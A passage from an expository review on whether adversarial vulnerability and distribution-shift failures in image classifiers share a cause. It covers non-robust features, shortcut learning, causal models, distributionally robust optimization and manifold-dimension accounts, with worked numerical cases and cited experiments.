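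A change of environment can cause the same failures without an adversary. If these features are unrelated to the label in the new environment, their mean is 0, the average is as likely to be positive as negative, and accuracy is 50%. An adversary with a budget of 0.04 would have had the same effect in the original environment. If the new environment reverses the link, so that the mean becomes −0.04·y, accuracy drops to 0.003%, as it did under the larger attack. Tsipras and colleagues considered only attacks, but the arithmetic is the same for a change of environment.

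An attack does this damage more easily than a shift does. If the new environment breaks the link for only half the features, the average still has a mean of 0.02·y and predicts the label correctly 97.7% of the time. The adversary moves all 10,000 features in the harmful direction at once, and few changes of camera or location would do that.

The original problem also has one strong feature, which equals y with probability 95% and −y otherwise. A classifier that uses only this feature is right 95% of the time. A perturbation of 0.08 does not affect it, and neither does a new environment, as long as the strong feature has the same relationship to the label there. Dropping the weak features therefore fixes both failures, as we would expect if they had a common cause, but lowers ordinary accuracy by five points.

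No training method can avoid this kind of trade-off. Tsipras and colleagues proved that, in a problem with these numbers, any classifier with 99% accuracy on ordinary inputs has at most 19% accuracy under the 0.08 attack. The strong feature is wrong in 5% of cases, so to reach 99% accuracy, the classifier must follow the weak features against the strong one in at least four fifths of those cases. An attacked input on which the strong feature is right looks exactly like one of those cases, so the classifier again follows the weak features at least four times in five, and gets the label wrong. It is therefore correct on at most a fifth of 95%, which is 19%.

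They also showed that, for a standard type of linear classifier, ordinary training produces a classifier that relies on the weak features and has less than 1% accuracy under attack. Adversarial training produces one that relies on the strong feature and has 95% accuracy with or without an attack.

The more features a classifier can combine, the less predictive each one needs to be. With d features, accuracy can exceed 99% when the label shifts each feature's mean by only 3/√d standard deviations, which is less than 0.008 for the 150,528 values of an ImageNet picture. But this calculation assumes independent features, and neighbouring values in a photograph are strongly correlated, so photographs might not contain such features.

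### Two experiments on photographs

In one experiment, Ilyas and colleagues tried to remove non-robust features from the CIFAR-10 training pictures. Nobody can list a picture's features, so they used an adversarially trained network to determine which ones to keep.

They trained this network with an ℓ2 budget of 0.5 and treated the activations in its second-to-last layer as the robust features. For each training picture, say a frog, they picked another training picture at random, say a truck. They adjusted the truck's pixels in 1,000 small steps until its activations were close to the frog's, and they labeled the result "frog". Any features the network ignores should be left over from the truck, and because they picked the truck at random, those features don't help predict the label. Finally, they trained a new network on the rebuilt pictures in the ordinary way and tested it on the original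 test pictures.

As a control, they repeated the procedure with an ordinary network in place of the adversarially trained one. The table gives the percentage of CIFAR-10 test images that each resulting network classified correctly.

| Training pictures | Training method | No attack | Attack, ℓ2 budget 0.25 | Attack, ℓ2 budget 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Ordinary | 95.25 | 4.49 | 0.0 |
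| Original | Adversarial | 90.83 | 82.48 | 70.90 |
| Rebuilt from robust network | Ordinary | 85.40 | 48.20 | 21.85 |
| Rebuilt from ordinary network | Ordinary | 87.68 | 0.82 | 0.0 |

A network trained in the ordinary way on the pictures rebuilt from the robust network resisted many attacks, even though its training included no attacked pictures. Stronger attacks, with up to 2,500 steps, lowered its accuracy by at most two points. Networks of other designs showed the same pattern, so the rebuilt pictures did not simply encode the first network's parameters. At least part of adversarial vulnerability therefore comes from the training data.

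The repair is only partial. At the larger attack budget, training on the rebuilt pictures gave about 22% accuracy, compared with about 71% for adversarial training. Ilyas and colleagues attribute the shortfall partly to differences between rebuilt and real pictures, and partly to the network being less robust on new pictures than on its training pictures.

The other experiment kept only the non-robust features. The researchers trained an ordinary network and chose a target class for each training picture. They perturbed each picture, using PGD with an ℓ2 budget of 0.5, until the network assigned it the target class, then labeled it as that class. A picture that anyone would call a dog might now be labeled "cat". They trained a new network from scratch on these pictures and tested it on ordinary pictures with correct labels.

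When the targets were random, the visible content of a picture had nothing to do with its label, and a network that learned only from visible content would have scored about 10%. The new network scored 63.3%. In a harder version, the target was always the next class in the list, so pictures with the same visible content consistently had the same wrong label. A network that learned from that content would have misclassified nearly every test picture, but the new network scored 43.7%. On a version of ImageNet with nine broad classes, the new network scored 87.9% with random targets and 64.4% with next-class targets, compared with 96.6% after normal training.

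A network can learn to recognise real cats from pictures of dogs, trucks and frogs that an attacker has altered so that another network classifies them as "cat". The perturbations must therefore contain patterns that also occur in ordinary pictures of cats and that predict the label on pictures the network has never seen. If adversarial perturbations only exploited accidents in one network's parameters, a second network would learn nothing useful from them.

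Gabriel Goh raised two objections. The first is that a perturbation might also slightly alter the visible features, and he found that with random targets a small part of the accuracy could come from this leak. The version with fixed targets is less affected because its visible features mostly point to the wrong label. The second is that the definitions allow an uninteresting kind of non-robust feature. If one adds to a robust feature a pattern that is unrelated to the label but very sensitive to tiny changes in the input, the sum still predicts the label and an adversary can reverse it. Ilyas and colleagues accept this but answer that a network could not have learned to classify real pictures from such features. That seems right, so their experiments are better evidence than their definitions.

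They also used the second experiment to explain why adversarial examples transfer, meaning that a perturbation computed against one network often fools another. Two networks trained on similar data will probably learn similar non-robust features, so reversing these features should fool both. The researchers trained five network designs on the relabeled pictures made with a single ResNet-50. The ResNet-50's adversarial examples most often fooled the designs that had learned most from these pictures. Five designs are a small sample, but the result fits the explanation.

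These results concern ordinary networks under ordinary attacks, and *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* describes some adversarial examples that use no non-robust features. A bigger gap for the question of a common cause is that the test pictures came from the same source as the training pictures. The experiments show that non-robust features are reliable in pictures from that source when there is no attacker, but they did not test whether those features would still predict the label in pictures from another source.

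### Shortcuts

Geirhos and colleagues give an account of failure under distribution shift that looks very similar. They group the rules a network could learn by which images they work on. Some rules fit the training images, some of these also work on new images from the same source, and fewer still work on images from other sources. A shortcut is a rule that works on new images from the same source but fails on images from other sources.

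They illustrate this with a small network trained to tell stars from moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new pictures with the same arrangement. When the researchers moved the shapes to other positions, its accuracy fell to chance, so it had learned to classify them by position rather than shape. Counting white pixels would also have worked, because the moons were smaller. As long as the test pictures follow the training arrangement, test scores can't distinguish a network that uses shape from one that uses position or size.

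Their examples from practice have the same structure. A network that recognises cows on grass may miss a cow on a beach, and another network described an empty green hillside as a "herd of grazing sheep". A pneumonia detector made reasonably good predictions while learning little about the disease, by combining hospital markers, such as a metal token visible on the scan, with each hospital's rate of pneumonia.

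Geirhos and colleagues give two reasons why shortcuts are so common. The usual training loss does little to make a network keep learning once a simple rule predicts the labels. Larger datasets also don't remove the shortcuts. For example, cows would still stand on grass in most photographs.

Geirhos and colleagues count the almost invisible patterns found by Ilyas and colleagues as shortcuts, and so conclude that adversarial examples "can at least partly" be seen as a consequence of shortcut learning. This qualified claim is sensible, since a perturbed image does, in a sense, come from a different distribution, and non-robust features do fail on it. But on that reading any feature that an adversary can reverse is a shortcut by definition, so calling it a shortcut doesn't help predict whether it will fail on images from another hospital.

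Some researchers who study robustness to distribution shift argued that the result of the two CIFAR-10 experiments was a special case of a principle their field had accepted for years, that models fail under shift because they rely on superficial statistics of the data. As an example without an attacker, they cited an experiment in which a network learned from ImageNet pictures filtered to keep only the finest detail. The filtered pictures look like blank grey rectangles to a person, yet the network chose the right label from 1,000 classes about half the time. In their view, adversarial examples result from searching for the most damaging way to disturb such statistics.

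Fixing both failures at once may be difficult. Adversarial training had made networks worse on fog and contrast changes, and the same researchers took this to mean that it biases networks towards different superficial statistics without ending their reliance on such statistics. The researchers who ran the two experiments agreed that models need to withstand many more kinds of change than small ℓ2 or ℓ∞ perturbations, and thought a wider range of tests would help to identify further non-robust features.

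The unified claim is still current. *Natural Jammers* (2026) reports a prevailing view of non-robust features as "spurious shortcuts". It presents a set of unaltered pictures from a standard test set on which robust models do better than ordinary ones, and argues that non-robust features mislead the ordinary models there. If so, non-robust features can cause errors without an attacker, as the feature account requires. These errors are not failures under distribution shift, however, because the pictures come from the standard test set. When two models make different mistakes, even the weaker one does better on some pictures, so the argument depends on the evidence about why the ordinary models fail on these.

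*On the Effects of Adversarial Perturbations on Distribution Robustness*, also from 2026, uses "non-robust" both for the features behind failures under shift and for those that adversaries exploit, which makes the two easy to confuse. Yet, like earlier work, it finds that adversarial training can harm robustness to shift, which would be odd if the two sets of features were the same.

### The causal version

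A spurious feature predicts the label without causing it, so several researchers have restated the feature account in terms of causes. Zhang, Gong and colleagues (2021) do this for adversarial examples in *CausalAdv*. They assume that two independent factors produce a picture, its content (such as the animal) and its style (everything irrelevant to the task), and that only the content determines the label.

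Style and label are then unrelated overall, but they become related once the picture is known. This happens whenever two independent causes have a common effect. A burglar and an earthquake can each set off an alarm, and someone who hears the alarm and then learns of an earthquake will think a burglar less likely. In the same way, a network that has a picture to work from can use its style as a clue to the label. Zhang and colleagues write the probability of a label given a picture as a sum over styles s:

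P(y | x) = sum over s of P(s | x) · P(y | x, s)

An attack could change either factor. The first describes the picture's style, and they argue that a perturbation too small to see can hardly change that drastically. They conclude that the adversary exploits the second, the link between style and label, and that networks are vulnerable to adversarial attacks because they rely too heavily on this link.

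They built a defence on this idea by adding a term to adversarial training that keeps the link between style and label similar on clean and attacked pictures. On CIFAR-10 with the usual ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, accuracy against a 20-step PGD attack rose from 51.92% to 54.44%, while accuracy on clean pictures fell from 83.56% to 80.42%. In a larger network, accuracy against AutoAttack, a stronger standard set of attacks, rose from 49.58% to 51.56%.

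These gains are real but modest, and they do little to establish the causal story. The conclusion that attacks exploit style follows almost directly from the assumption that anything a person would not notice is style. The method estimates "style" as the part of the network's internal representation that is statistically independent of the part used to predict the label, and it never measures lighting, background or any other actual style. The experiments test only attacks, so they don't show whether the style an adversary exploits is the same style that varies between hospitals or cameras.

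Fokoué (2026), in *Causality as the Statistical Conscience of Artificial Intelligence*, attributes both failure under distribution shift and two problems of language-model systems to spurious features, but does not include adversarial examples. In one of his simulations, each object has a shape, which imperfectly determines its label, and a colour, which only tends to agree with the label in the training data. When colour agreed with the label 98% of the time in training and only 2% in the new environment, an ordinary classifier's accuracy there fell to 14%. A classifier that used only shape stayed near 85% in both.

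Abdelsamea, Anyimadu and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Transfer in Medical Image Analysis*, argue similarly that medical imaging models that rely on features such as device markers fail at new hospitals. They caution that it is largely unverified whether current methods recover causes or only correlations that happen to be stable.

Causal reasoning therefore explains well why a network that relies on colour or device markers fails in new settings. It can explain adversarial examples only if adversaries exploit the same kind of feature.

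### Features that fail in only one way

That premise combines two separate properties of a feature: whether a perturbation within the budget can reverse it, and whether its link to the label holds from one environment to another. A feature can have either property, both or neither.

| | Keeps its link to the label elsewhere | Loses its link to the label elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| **A small change can reverse it** | Fails under attack only (the fine grain of an animal's fur) | Fails under attack and under shift (the faint grain of one hospital's scanner) |
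| **A small change cannot reverse it** | Fails under neither (a bird's shape) | Fails under shift only (the water behind a bird) |

The examples are illustrations, not measurements. The scanner example is adapted from Fokoué's case of a hospital that uses its high-resolution equipment mostly for high-risk patients, so fine image texture is correlated with disease only at that hospital. The 10,000 weak features behave like the scanner's grain. The cows on grass and the metal token behave like the water, as does the colour in Fokoué's simulation if the colour differences are large. The two failures share a cause only where a feature is both easy to reverse and unstable, and the two CIFAR-10 experiments provide no evidence about stability.

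The feature account has a reasonable defence here. Ilyas and colleagues define a feature as a function that the network computes, and this function may be fragile even if the thing it detects is not. A small perturbation cannot remove a lake, but it could hide the fine ripples that a network might use to detect one. The lake detector would then fail under attack, and because the lake is a spurious feature, the network would also fail under shift. This is possible, but the two failures would still have different origins. The attack would succeed because of how the network detects lakes, while the shift would do damage because lakes don't determine what kind of bird is in the picture. Teaching the network to detect lakes more reliably would stop the attack but leave the landbirds misclassified.

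With some of these combinations, fixing one failure can cause the other. In a modified version of the worked case, the 10,000 weak features are fine details of plumage, which keep their link to the label everywhere. The strong feature is the background, which agrees with the label 95% of the time in the training environment and 50% of the time in a new one. A classifier that averages the weak features is right 99.997% of the time in both environments, though the attack still defeats it. Adversarial training moves the classifier to the strong feature, as before, which makes it 95% accurate under attack in the training environment but only 50% accurate in the new one.

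Adversarial training fixed both failures in the first version of the case, but in this one it removes the adversarial vulnerability and creates a new failure under distribution shift. The mathematics of training is identical, and the two versions differ only in which features are stable. Moayeri and colleagues found that adversarially trained networks rely more on backgrounds, which looks more like the second version. *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions* (2025) likewise notes that adversarial robustness has not translated into robustness to distribution shift, although it attributes failures under shift to shortcuts.

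## The case that an adversarial example is a worst-case distribution shift

The feature account works only if attackers exploit the same features that fail in new environments. The worst-case-shift account doesn't need that assumption, because it treats the attack itself as the most damaging distribution shift within a stated set.

For one choice of set, this is a theorem with a short proof.

### Distributionally robust optimization

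Ordinary training minimises the average loss on the training distribution, which works if future data look the same. Distributionally robust optimization (DRO) replaces this single distribution with a set of distributions, the uncertainty set U, and prepares for the worst of them:

minimise over θ [ max over P in U of the average of L(θ, x, y), with (x, y) drawn from P ]

Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann (2024), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization*, credit the idea to Herbert Scarf, who in 1958 studied how much stock a newsvendor should order when only the mean and variance of demand are known. A set defined by mean and variance includes some implausible distributions, so later researchers often used the set of all distributions within some distance of the observed data instead. As that distance shrinks to zero, distributionally robust optimization becomes ordinary training.

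There are two common ways to measure the distance, and they produce very different sets. A divergence compares how probable each picture is under the two distributions, so sets based on it mostly contain distributions with the same pictures in different proportions. A Wasserstein distance measures how far the pictures must move to turn one distribution into the other, using a transport plan that pairs each picture in one distribution with a picture in the other. The 1-Wasserstein distance is the smallest average distance between paired pictures that any plan can achieve, and the ∞-Wasserstein distance is the smallest maximum distance. Two distributions are therefore within ε of each other in ∞-Wasserstein distance exactly when some plan moves no picture by more than ε (Pydi and Jog, 2022, *The Many Faces of Adversarial Risk*).

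### Why the worst shift in the ε-ball is the usual attack

Let U be the set of distributions within ∞-Wasserstein distance ε of the data distribution, with the constraint that every picture keeps its label when it moves. The worst-case loss over U equals the usual adversarial loss, which is the average of the highest loss an adversary can cause within ε of each picture. The proof shows that neither can exceed the other.

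Replacing each picture x with x*, the picture within ε of x that has the highest loss, gives a new distribution. No picture has moved by more than ε, so this distribution belongs to U. Its average loss is the adversarial loss, so the worst distribution in U has at least that average loss.

For any distribution in U, some transport plan pairs each of its pictures x′ with an original picture x that has the same label and lies within ε. The adversary could have chosen x′, so the loss at x′ is at most the worst loss within ε of x. Averaging over all pairs shows that the loss under this distribution is at most the adversarial loss. This holds for the worst distribution in U too, so the two quantities are equal.

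Staib and Jegelka (2017) proved this equality in *Distributionally Robust Deep Learning as a Generalization of Adversarial Training*. The proof needs some technical conditions, and *Adversarial Risk Bounds via Function Transformation* (2018) gives a version for any loss that is continuous or takes finitely many values. Without such conditions, the adversarial loss may not be well defined. Pydi and Jog show that the set of images an adversary can push into error is sometimes too irregular to have a probability, and they identify when the different definitions of adversarial loss agree.

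Since no picture changes its label, the share of each class stays fixed. U therefore excludes any shift in which a disease becomes more common, however large ε is.

With other Wasserstein distances the adversary is stronger, because it can move some pictures less and others more. Suppose a test set has four pictures whose nearest errors lie at distances 0.1, 0.2, 0.7 and 1.1. The usual adversary, which can move each picture by up to ε = 0.25, reaches two of these errors. An adversary limited to an average movement of 0.25 can move the pictures by 1.0 in total, which is just enough to reach three. Staib and Jegelka show that, for all of these distances, the worst-case loss over a Wasserstein ball of radius ε is at least the usual adversarial loss.

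### Two training methods and their guarantees

The inequality means that a model's adversarial loss is no higher than its worst-case loss over any of these balls. Staib and Jegelka apply this to new data, noting that if the true distribution lies within ε₁ of the training set, then training against a ball of radius ε₁ + ε₂ guards against attacks of size ε₂ on the true distribution, including attacks on pictures the model has never seen.

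In high dimensions, the ε₁ in this second guarantee can be very large. On Gilmer and colleagues' 500-dimensional sphere, the closest two of 10,000 random points were 1.25 apart, so a training set of that size would typically lie more than 1 away from the true distribution, while the other class was only 0.3 away. An adversary allowed to move points that far could move every point of one class onto the other, and no classifier could learn the task.

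Their experiments on MNIST agree with the theory. When they trained networks against Wasserstein adversaries and penalised large individual movements increasingly heavily, the results approached those of ordinary one-step adversarial training. But training against the stronger adversary did not make networks more robust. Networks given ordinary multi-step adversarial training resisted attacks best, and one-step training did as well as the better of their two methods. They suggest that their algorithms may not have found the true worst case, or that the networks became less resistant to ordinary attacks while learning to resist the stronger adversary.

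Sinha, Namkoong and Duchi (2017), in *Certifying Some Distributional Robustness with Principled Adversarial Training*, replaced the fixed budget with a price. Their adversary may move a picture any distance but pays γ for each unit of squared distance:

φ(x) = max over x′ of [ L(θ, x′, y) − γ · ‖x′ − x‖² ]

Subtracting a penalty for changing the picture makes the search much easier if the loss is smooth and γ is large enough. There is then a single peak around each picture, so following the gradient can't get stuck on a lower one, as PGD can. Networks with standard ReLU units are not smooth, so Sinha and colleagues used a smooth alternative. Their training took 5 to 10 times as long as ordinary training, about the same as other adversarial methods.

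Their guarantee is an upper bound on the loss under every distribution within a distance ρ of the true one, where ρ is an average squared movement. With high probability,

worst-case loss ≤ γρ + average of φ over the training set + an error term that shrinks as 1/√n

where n is the number of training examples. A failed attack gives no such bound. However, Sinha and colleagues warn that the error term may be too large for security-critical uses, because it grows with the complexity of the network. The method also loses its guarantees when γ is small, which corresponds to a large budget.

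This limit may explain why the two groups ranked the methods differently. Sinha and colleagues found that their networks resisted small attacks on MNIST better than PGD-trained networks did, but resisted large attacks less well. Staib and Jegelka tested ℓ∞ budgets of up to 0.2, far above the 8/255 usual for photographs, and in those tests Sinha and colleagues' method produced less robust networks than multi-step adversarial training did.

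### Changing the groups and leaving the pictures alone

Other researchers use the same minimax formula but leave the pictures unaltered. They divide the data into groups, such as waterbirds on water and waterbirds on land, and the uncertainty set contains every mixture of those groups. A mixture's average loss is a weighted average of the group losses, so the worst mixture consists entirely of the group with the highest loss.

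A hypothetical bird classifier correctly labels 98% of birds on their usual background and 60% of birds on other backgrounds. Birds on their usual background make up 95% of the data, so its overall accuracy is 0.95 × 98% + 0.05 × 60% = 96.1%. The table gives its accuracy on other distributions made from the same pictures.

| Test distribution | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Original mixture, 95% and 5% | 96.1 |
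| Both groups equally common | 79 |
| Worst mixture of the two groups | 60 |
| Worst reweighting in which no picture counts more than 20 times | 22 |

Every row uses unaltered pictures. In the last row, the adversary ignores the groups and can put extra weight on any picture. The model gets 3.9% of the original pictures wrong, and giving those pictures 20 times their usual weight makes them 78% of the new distribution. The worst case therefore depends heavily on which distributions the adversary can choose from, even for one model and one collection of pictures.

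The simplest repair is to reweight the training data. Liu and colleagues describe importance reweighting, which multiplies each example's loss by its probability in the target environment divided by its probability in the training data. Preparing the hypothetical classifier for balanced groups would mean weighting each bird on an unusual background by 10 and every other bird by about 0.53. When the groups are unlabelled, some methods guess them. Just Train Twice, for example, trains a simple first model, then gives the examples that model misclassified more weight when training a second.

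Sagawa and colleagues trained networks to minimize the loss on the worst-performing group, but at first this failed. Large networks can fit every training example, so the training loss was already close to zero in every group, and the errors appeared only on new examples from the rare groups. Stronger regularization, either by penalizing large weights more heavily or by stopping training earlier, raised worst-group accuracy by 10 to 40 percentage points on two image tasks and a language task, while average accuracy stayed high.

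That is a large gain against a distribution shift failure, but it came from giving the optimizer the right groups and limiting how closely the network fitted its training data, without perturbing any images.

### What the shared mathematics provides

Treating an attack as a choice of distribution lets researchers apply tools from optimal transport and game theory. For two classes, Pydi and Jog use a game between a classifier and an adversary to show that the lowest possible adversarial error equals the error of the best ordinary classifier on some pair of shifted class distributions, each within ε of the original. This limits the adversarial robustness of any classifier, however it was trained. The common formula also makes it easy to compare methods. *Unification and Optimization of Robust Supervised Learning* (2026), for example, treats adversarial training as the special case of Wasserstein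 DRO in which the adversary moves each input separately.

None of this shows that the two failures are connected in a particular model, because a guarantee over one set of distributions doesn't cover distributions outside it. Suppose the hypothetical bird classifier never changes its label within ε of any picture. An attacker can't lower its accuracy below 96.1%, but it still gets 79% on balanced groups. Another classifier might score 98% on both groups, and so on any mixture of them, but have an error within ε of every picture, so its accuracy under attack would be zero. In trained models, the two kinds of robustness may still increase together, or one may increase as the other falls. *On the Effects of Adversarial Perturbations on Distribution Robustness* finds both outcomes in a simplified model, depending partly on how easy the core and spurious features are to separate.

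An image with a swapped background is far outside the usual ε-ball around the original. If the background fills half of a CIFAR-sized image and the swap changes each background value by 0.3, the new image is 0.3 from the original in ℓ∞, nearly 10 times the usual budget of 8/255. In ℓ2 the distance is about 11.8, more than 20 times the budget of 0.5 that Ilyas and colleagues used.

Enlarging the ball to include such a swap doesn't work either, because a ball that large also contains changes that destroy the subject of the picture. With an ℓ∞ radius of 0.5, an adversary could turn every picture into the same flat grey, and no classifier could do better than guessing.

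The 1-Wasserstein ball looks more promising because it lets a few pictures move a long way if the rest stay put. With an ℓ2 radius of 0.5, an adversary could swap the backgrounds of about 4% of the pictures, which would lower the hypothetical classifier's accuracy from 96.1% to about 94.5%. Balancing the groups would mean swapping 45% of the backgrounds, which needs a radius of about 5.3. An adversary with that radius could do far more damage by making small changes to many pictures, since ordinary CIFAR-10 networks often have errors only 0.1 or 0.2 away. Training against this ball would therefore mostly prepare a model for those small changes.

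Even when the real shift lies inside the set, it may do much less harm than the worst case. An adversary picks the worst distribution for a particular model, whereas a change such as a hospital's new scanner isn't chosen to make the model fail. In the earlier example with 10,000 weak features, an adversary who could change each feature by 0.08 reduced accuracy almost to zero. Suppose that a new environment also shifts each feature by 0.08, but up or down at random. This shift lies in the same ball, but the changes almost cancel in the average, and accuracy typically stays above 99.99%.

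*Statistical Properties of Robust Learning under Distributional Shifts* (2026) treats this gap between the worst loss in the ball and the loss under the actual shift as the drawback of DRO's caution. The gap is zero if the actual shift is the worst one, but the paper notes that real shifts often don't align with the worst direction. It also cites earlier work in which enlarging the uncertainty set made performance worse.

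### Choosing better sets

Defenders of the worst-case approach can fairly reply that the ε-ball is only one possible set. The mathematics works with any set, so researchers should choose one that contains the shifts they expect.

Robey (2024), in *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning*, takes this approach with learned models of natural variation. Adversarial training adds a perturbation δ to a picture x. Robey's method instead passes the picture through a generative network G, which researchers have trained on pictures from different environments, and δ controls how G changes it. The training problem is the same as before, except that G(x, δ) replaces x + δ:

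minimise over θ the average of [ max over δ of L(θ, G(x, δ), y) ]

If G has learned to turn clear scenes into snowy ones, the adversary searches for the snow that most increases the classifier's loss. The snow can change the image by a large ℓ∞ or ℓ2 distance and still leave the subject recognisable.

Robey extends the idea to domain generalization, where a model trains on data from several environments and must then work in a new one. The tests include medical images, satellite images and a set of photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches. Robey reports that the thesis's algorithms, including the learned models, achieved state-of-the-art results in medical imaging, molecular identification and image classification. One of the other algorithms aims to perform well in most environments instead of the worst one, which avoids some of the drawbacks of excessive caution.

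These results support the reply, but the generative network can only learn kinds of variation that occur in its training data. If every hospital in the data uses the same brand of scanner, the network cannot learn how another brand changes an image. Researchers therefore need examples of the relevant kind of shift, or at least of several environments that differ in similar ways. A plausible guess about the shift may not be enough, as Yin and colleagues found with their fog-like noise.

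*Generative models for decision-making under distributional shift* (2026) also uses generative models to construct distributions that are meant to be "adverse but plausible". Its adversary, much like Sinha and colleagues', tries to raise the loss but is penalized for moving away from the data. Plausibility therefore depends on how distance is measured. If the measure is ℓ2 distance between pixels, a landbird on a beach counts as less plausible than a landbird with faint noise designed to fool the classifier.

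Even for corruptions, it is hard to choose how large a shift to allow for. *A Unified Perspective on Conformal Prediction and Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026) tested several versions of conformal prediction on ImageNet-C. Conformal prediction outputs a set of labels, such as "cat or fox", that should contain the correct one at a chosen rate. The standard version missed that rate under every corruption tested. Versions that allowed for a shift, including two based on the ∞-Wasserstein distance, included the correct label more often, but all of them got worse as the corruptions grew more severe. Allowing for a larger shift also produced larger sets of labels, and the ∞-Wasserstein correction pushed them towards including every class.

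## The case that the two failures have separate causes

If all of a classifier's future pictures came from the same source as its training pictures, it could never fail under distribution shift, but an attacker could still fool it. Supporters of separate causes therefore look for a property that makes a network easy to attack and has nothing to do with where its data come from. Spurious features already explain quite well why a network mislabels landbirds at the seaside, so these supporters need an explanation of adversarial examples that doesn't rely on spurious features.

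### How many pictures a network would call a cat

A CIFAR-10 network gives a label to every possible picture of the right size, and nearly all of these look like television static. Salvatore and colleagues trace adversarial examples to the way a network divides up all these pictures. They define a network's perceptual manifold for a class c as the set of pictures to which the network assigns that class with a probability above 90%:

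PM(c) = { x : p(c | x) > 0.9 }

People have a similar set for each class, such as the pictures they would confidently call a cat. Salvatore and colleagues argue that the network's set is vastly larger.

Nobody can list the set, so they sample from it. They start with an image of random static, compute the gradient of the log-probability of "cat", and take a step in that direction. They then move any colour value that has left the allowed range back into it, and repeat until the probability passes 90%. The procedure resembles PGD, but it starts from static, raises the probability of a chosen class and has no perturbation budget.

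They measure the dimension of the resulting cloud of samples in two ways. The participation ratio uses the variances λ of the samples along their principal directions:

PR = (sum of all λ)² / (sum of all λ²)

If the samples vary equally in ten directions and not at all in the rest, the ratio is 10. Variances of 4, 1 and 1 give a ratio of 36/18 = 2, because directions with little variance count for less. The other measure estimates the dimension from the ratio between each sample's distances to its nearest and second-nearest neighbours, which are almost equal in a high-dimensional cloud. The number of samples needed for an exact answer grows exponentially with the dimension, so this measure gives only a lower bound for a network's set.

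Photographs of one CIFAR-10 class have a dimension of about 10 by the participation ratio and about 20 by the neighbour measure. For samples from an ordinarily trained network, the participation ratio is about 3,060 out of a possible 3,072, and the neighbour measure gives at least 500. On ImageNet, photographs of one class have a participation ratio of about 20, while samples from a standard ResNet-50 exceed 130,000 out of 150,528. Volume usually grows exponentially with dimension, so Salvatore and colleagues conclude that a network confidently assigns to each class exponentially many pictures that no person would put there. Most of their samples still look like static.

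They found the same thing in CLIP, a model trained on pictures paired with text that generalises well to new tasks. CLIP scores how well a picture matches a phrase. Real photographs score about 0.3 for a vague phrase such as "an image of a cat", and the researchers required a score of 0.6. The samples for "a photo of a bedroom" had a participation ratio above 135,000, and so did the samples for a string of random letters.

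### From dimension to distance

A set that fills almost all of image space should lie close to every picture. Salvatore and colleagues made this precise for a simplified case, in which the set is an ellipsoid with d dimensions, placed at random in a space with D dimensions. The expected squared distance from a random picture to the ellipsoid is roughly

(D − d)/6 + [ max(0, √(d/6) − R) ]²

where R is the ellipsoid's root-mean-square radius. The first term covers the directions in which the ellipsoid has no extent. In each of them, the picture and the ellipsoid's centre are two independent random numbers between 0 and 1, and their squared difference averages 1/6. The second term covers the other d directions, where the picture is at a distance only if it lies beyond the ellipsoid's edge.

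With D = 3,072 and d = 20, the squared distance is about 509, almost the same as between two random pictures. Salvatore and colleagues report that it falls to about 50 when the ellipsoid has all 3,072 dimensions. The formula gives about 11 for the radii they used, because it treats the ellipsoid as a sphere, but the drop is large either way. A squared distance of 50 is a distance of about 7, four times the longest perturbation that the usual budget of 8/255 allows. The simplified case explains why a higher-dimensional set is closer, but not why real networks have errors as close as they do.

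The theory predicts that networks that resist attack better should have lower-dimensional sets, and that these sets should lie further from any given picture. Salvatore and colleagues found that both predictions held across 18 CIFAR-10 networks, most from RobustBench, a public leaderboard of networks that resist attack. The participation ratio fell from about 3,060 for the ordinary network to about 250 for the most robust ones. The squared distance from static was close to zero for the highest-dimensional sets and about 600 for the lowest-dimensional ones. Distances from photographs were slightly shorter but followed the same pattern. In a network with 71% accuracy under attack, samples from the classes with the lowest dimensions (deer, dog and horse) looked like the animals.

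None of the 18 networks was trained specifically to reduce the dimension, so the trend was not built in by design. But a correlation across networks can't show which property produces the other, or whether adversarial training produces both. Testing this would require lowering the dimension without adversarial training and checking whether robustness increases. One of the 18 networks also fits the theory poorly. It kept 43% accuracy under attack, compared with 0% for the ordinary network, yet its participation ratio for frogs was still 3,016.

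The two measurements also depend on each other. Each sample starts as static, and the search stops as soon as the network is confident. If a tiny change is enough, the samples remain essentially static, which varies in every direction. A million pictures of pure static have a participation ratio of about 3,063 at CIFAR size and about 131,000 at ImageNet size, close to the figures for the ordinary networks. An ordinary network's "cat" set therefore has a high dimension mostly because a small change to nearly any picture of static makes the network classify it as a cat. This sensitivity looks more like adversarial vulnerability itself, measured around static, than a cause of it.

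The 90% threshold may also exaggerate the trend. Robust networks are typically only 60–70% confident about photographs they label correctly, whereas ordinary networks are often more than 95% confident, so the threshold selects typical cases for an ordinary network but extreme ones for a robust network.

A supporter of a shared cause can reply that when a network confidently calls static a cat, it is failing on a picture unlike its training data, which amounts to a failure under distribution shift. If the same overconfidence about unfamiliar pictures caused both failures, networks with smaller sets should also do better in fog or with new backgrounds. Salvatore and colleagues didn't test this. The evidence from other adversarially trained networks mostly suggests they don't, since Ford and colleagues' network did worse on severe fog and Moayeri and colleagues' networks relied more on backgrounds.

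Salvatore and colleagues object to the feature account because robust networks compress their entire set and do not merely ignore particular features. Supporters of the account have a better reply to this, which is that when a network has stopped using thousands of weak features, the search can reach 90% confidence only by changing the remaining strong ones a great deal. That alone could concentrate the variance of the samples in a few directions and lower the participation ratio.

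### A task with no spurious features

The experiment by Kindermans and Staats is harder for shared-cause accounts to explain, because a single network had one failure without the other. The network had to decide whether a curve in a 60-by-60 picture crosses itself. One program drew each curve from a list of numbers, the curve's code, and another computed the correct label. The researchers trained the network on 66 million pictures, about 55 times as many as ImageNet has. Because they controlled how the data was generated, they could be confident that it contained no spurious correlations.

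They also wrote a second program that draws curves in a different style, which provides a mild distribution shift. The table gives the accuracy of the network trained on the first program's curves and of a similar network whose training pictures also had Gaussian noise.

| Test | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| New curves from the same program | 98.75 |
| Curves from the other program | 98.72 |
| Attack on the pixels, ℓ2 budget 0.15 | 12.86 |
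| Most effective attack on the code | 94.8 |
| Attack on the pixels, ℓ2 budget 0.15, after noise training | 92.84 |

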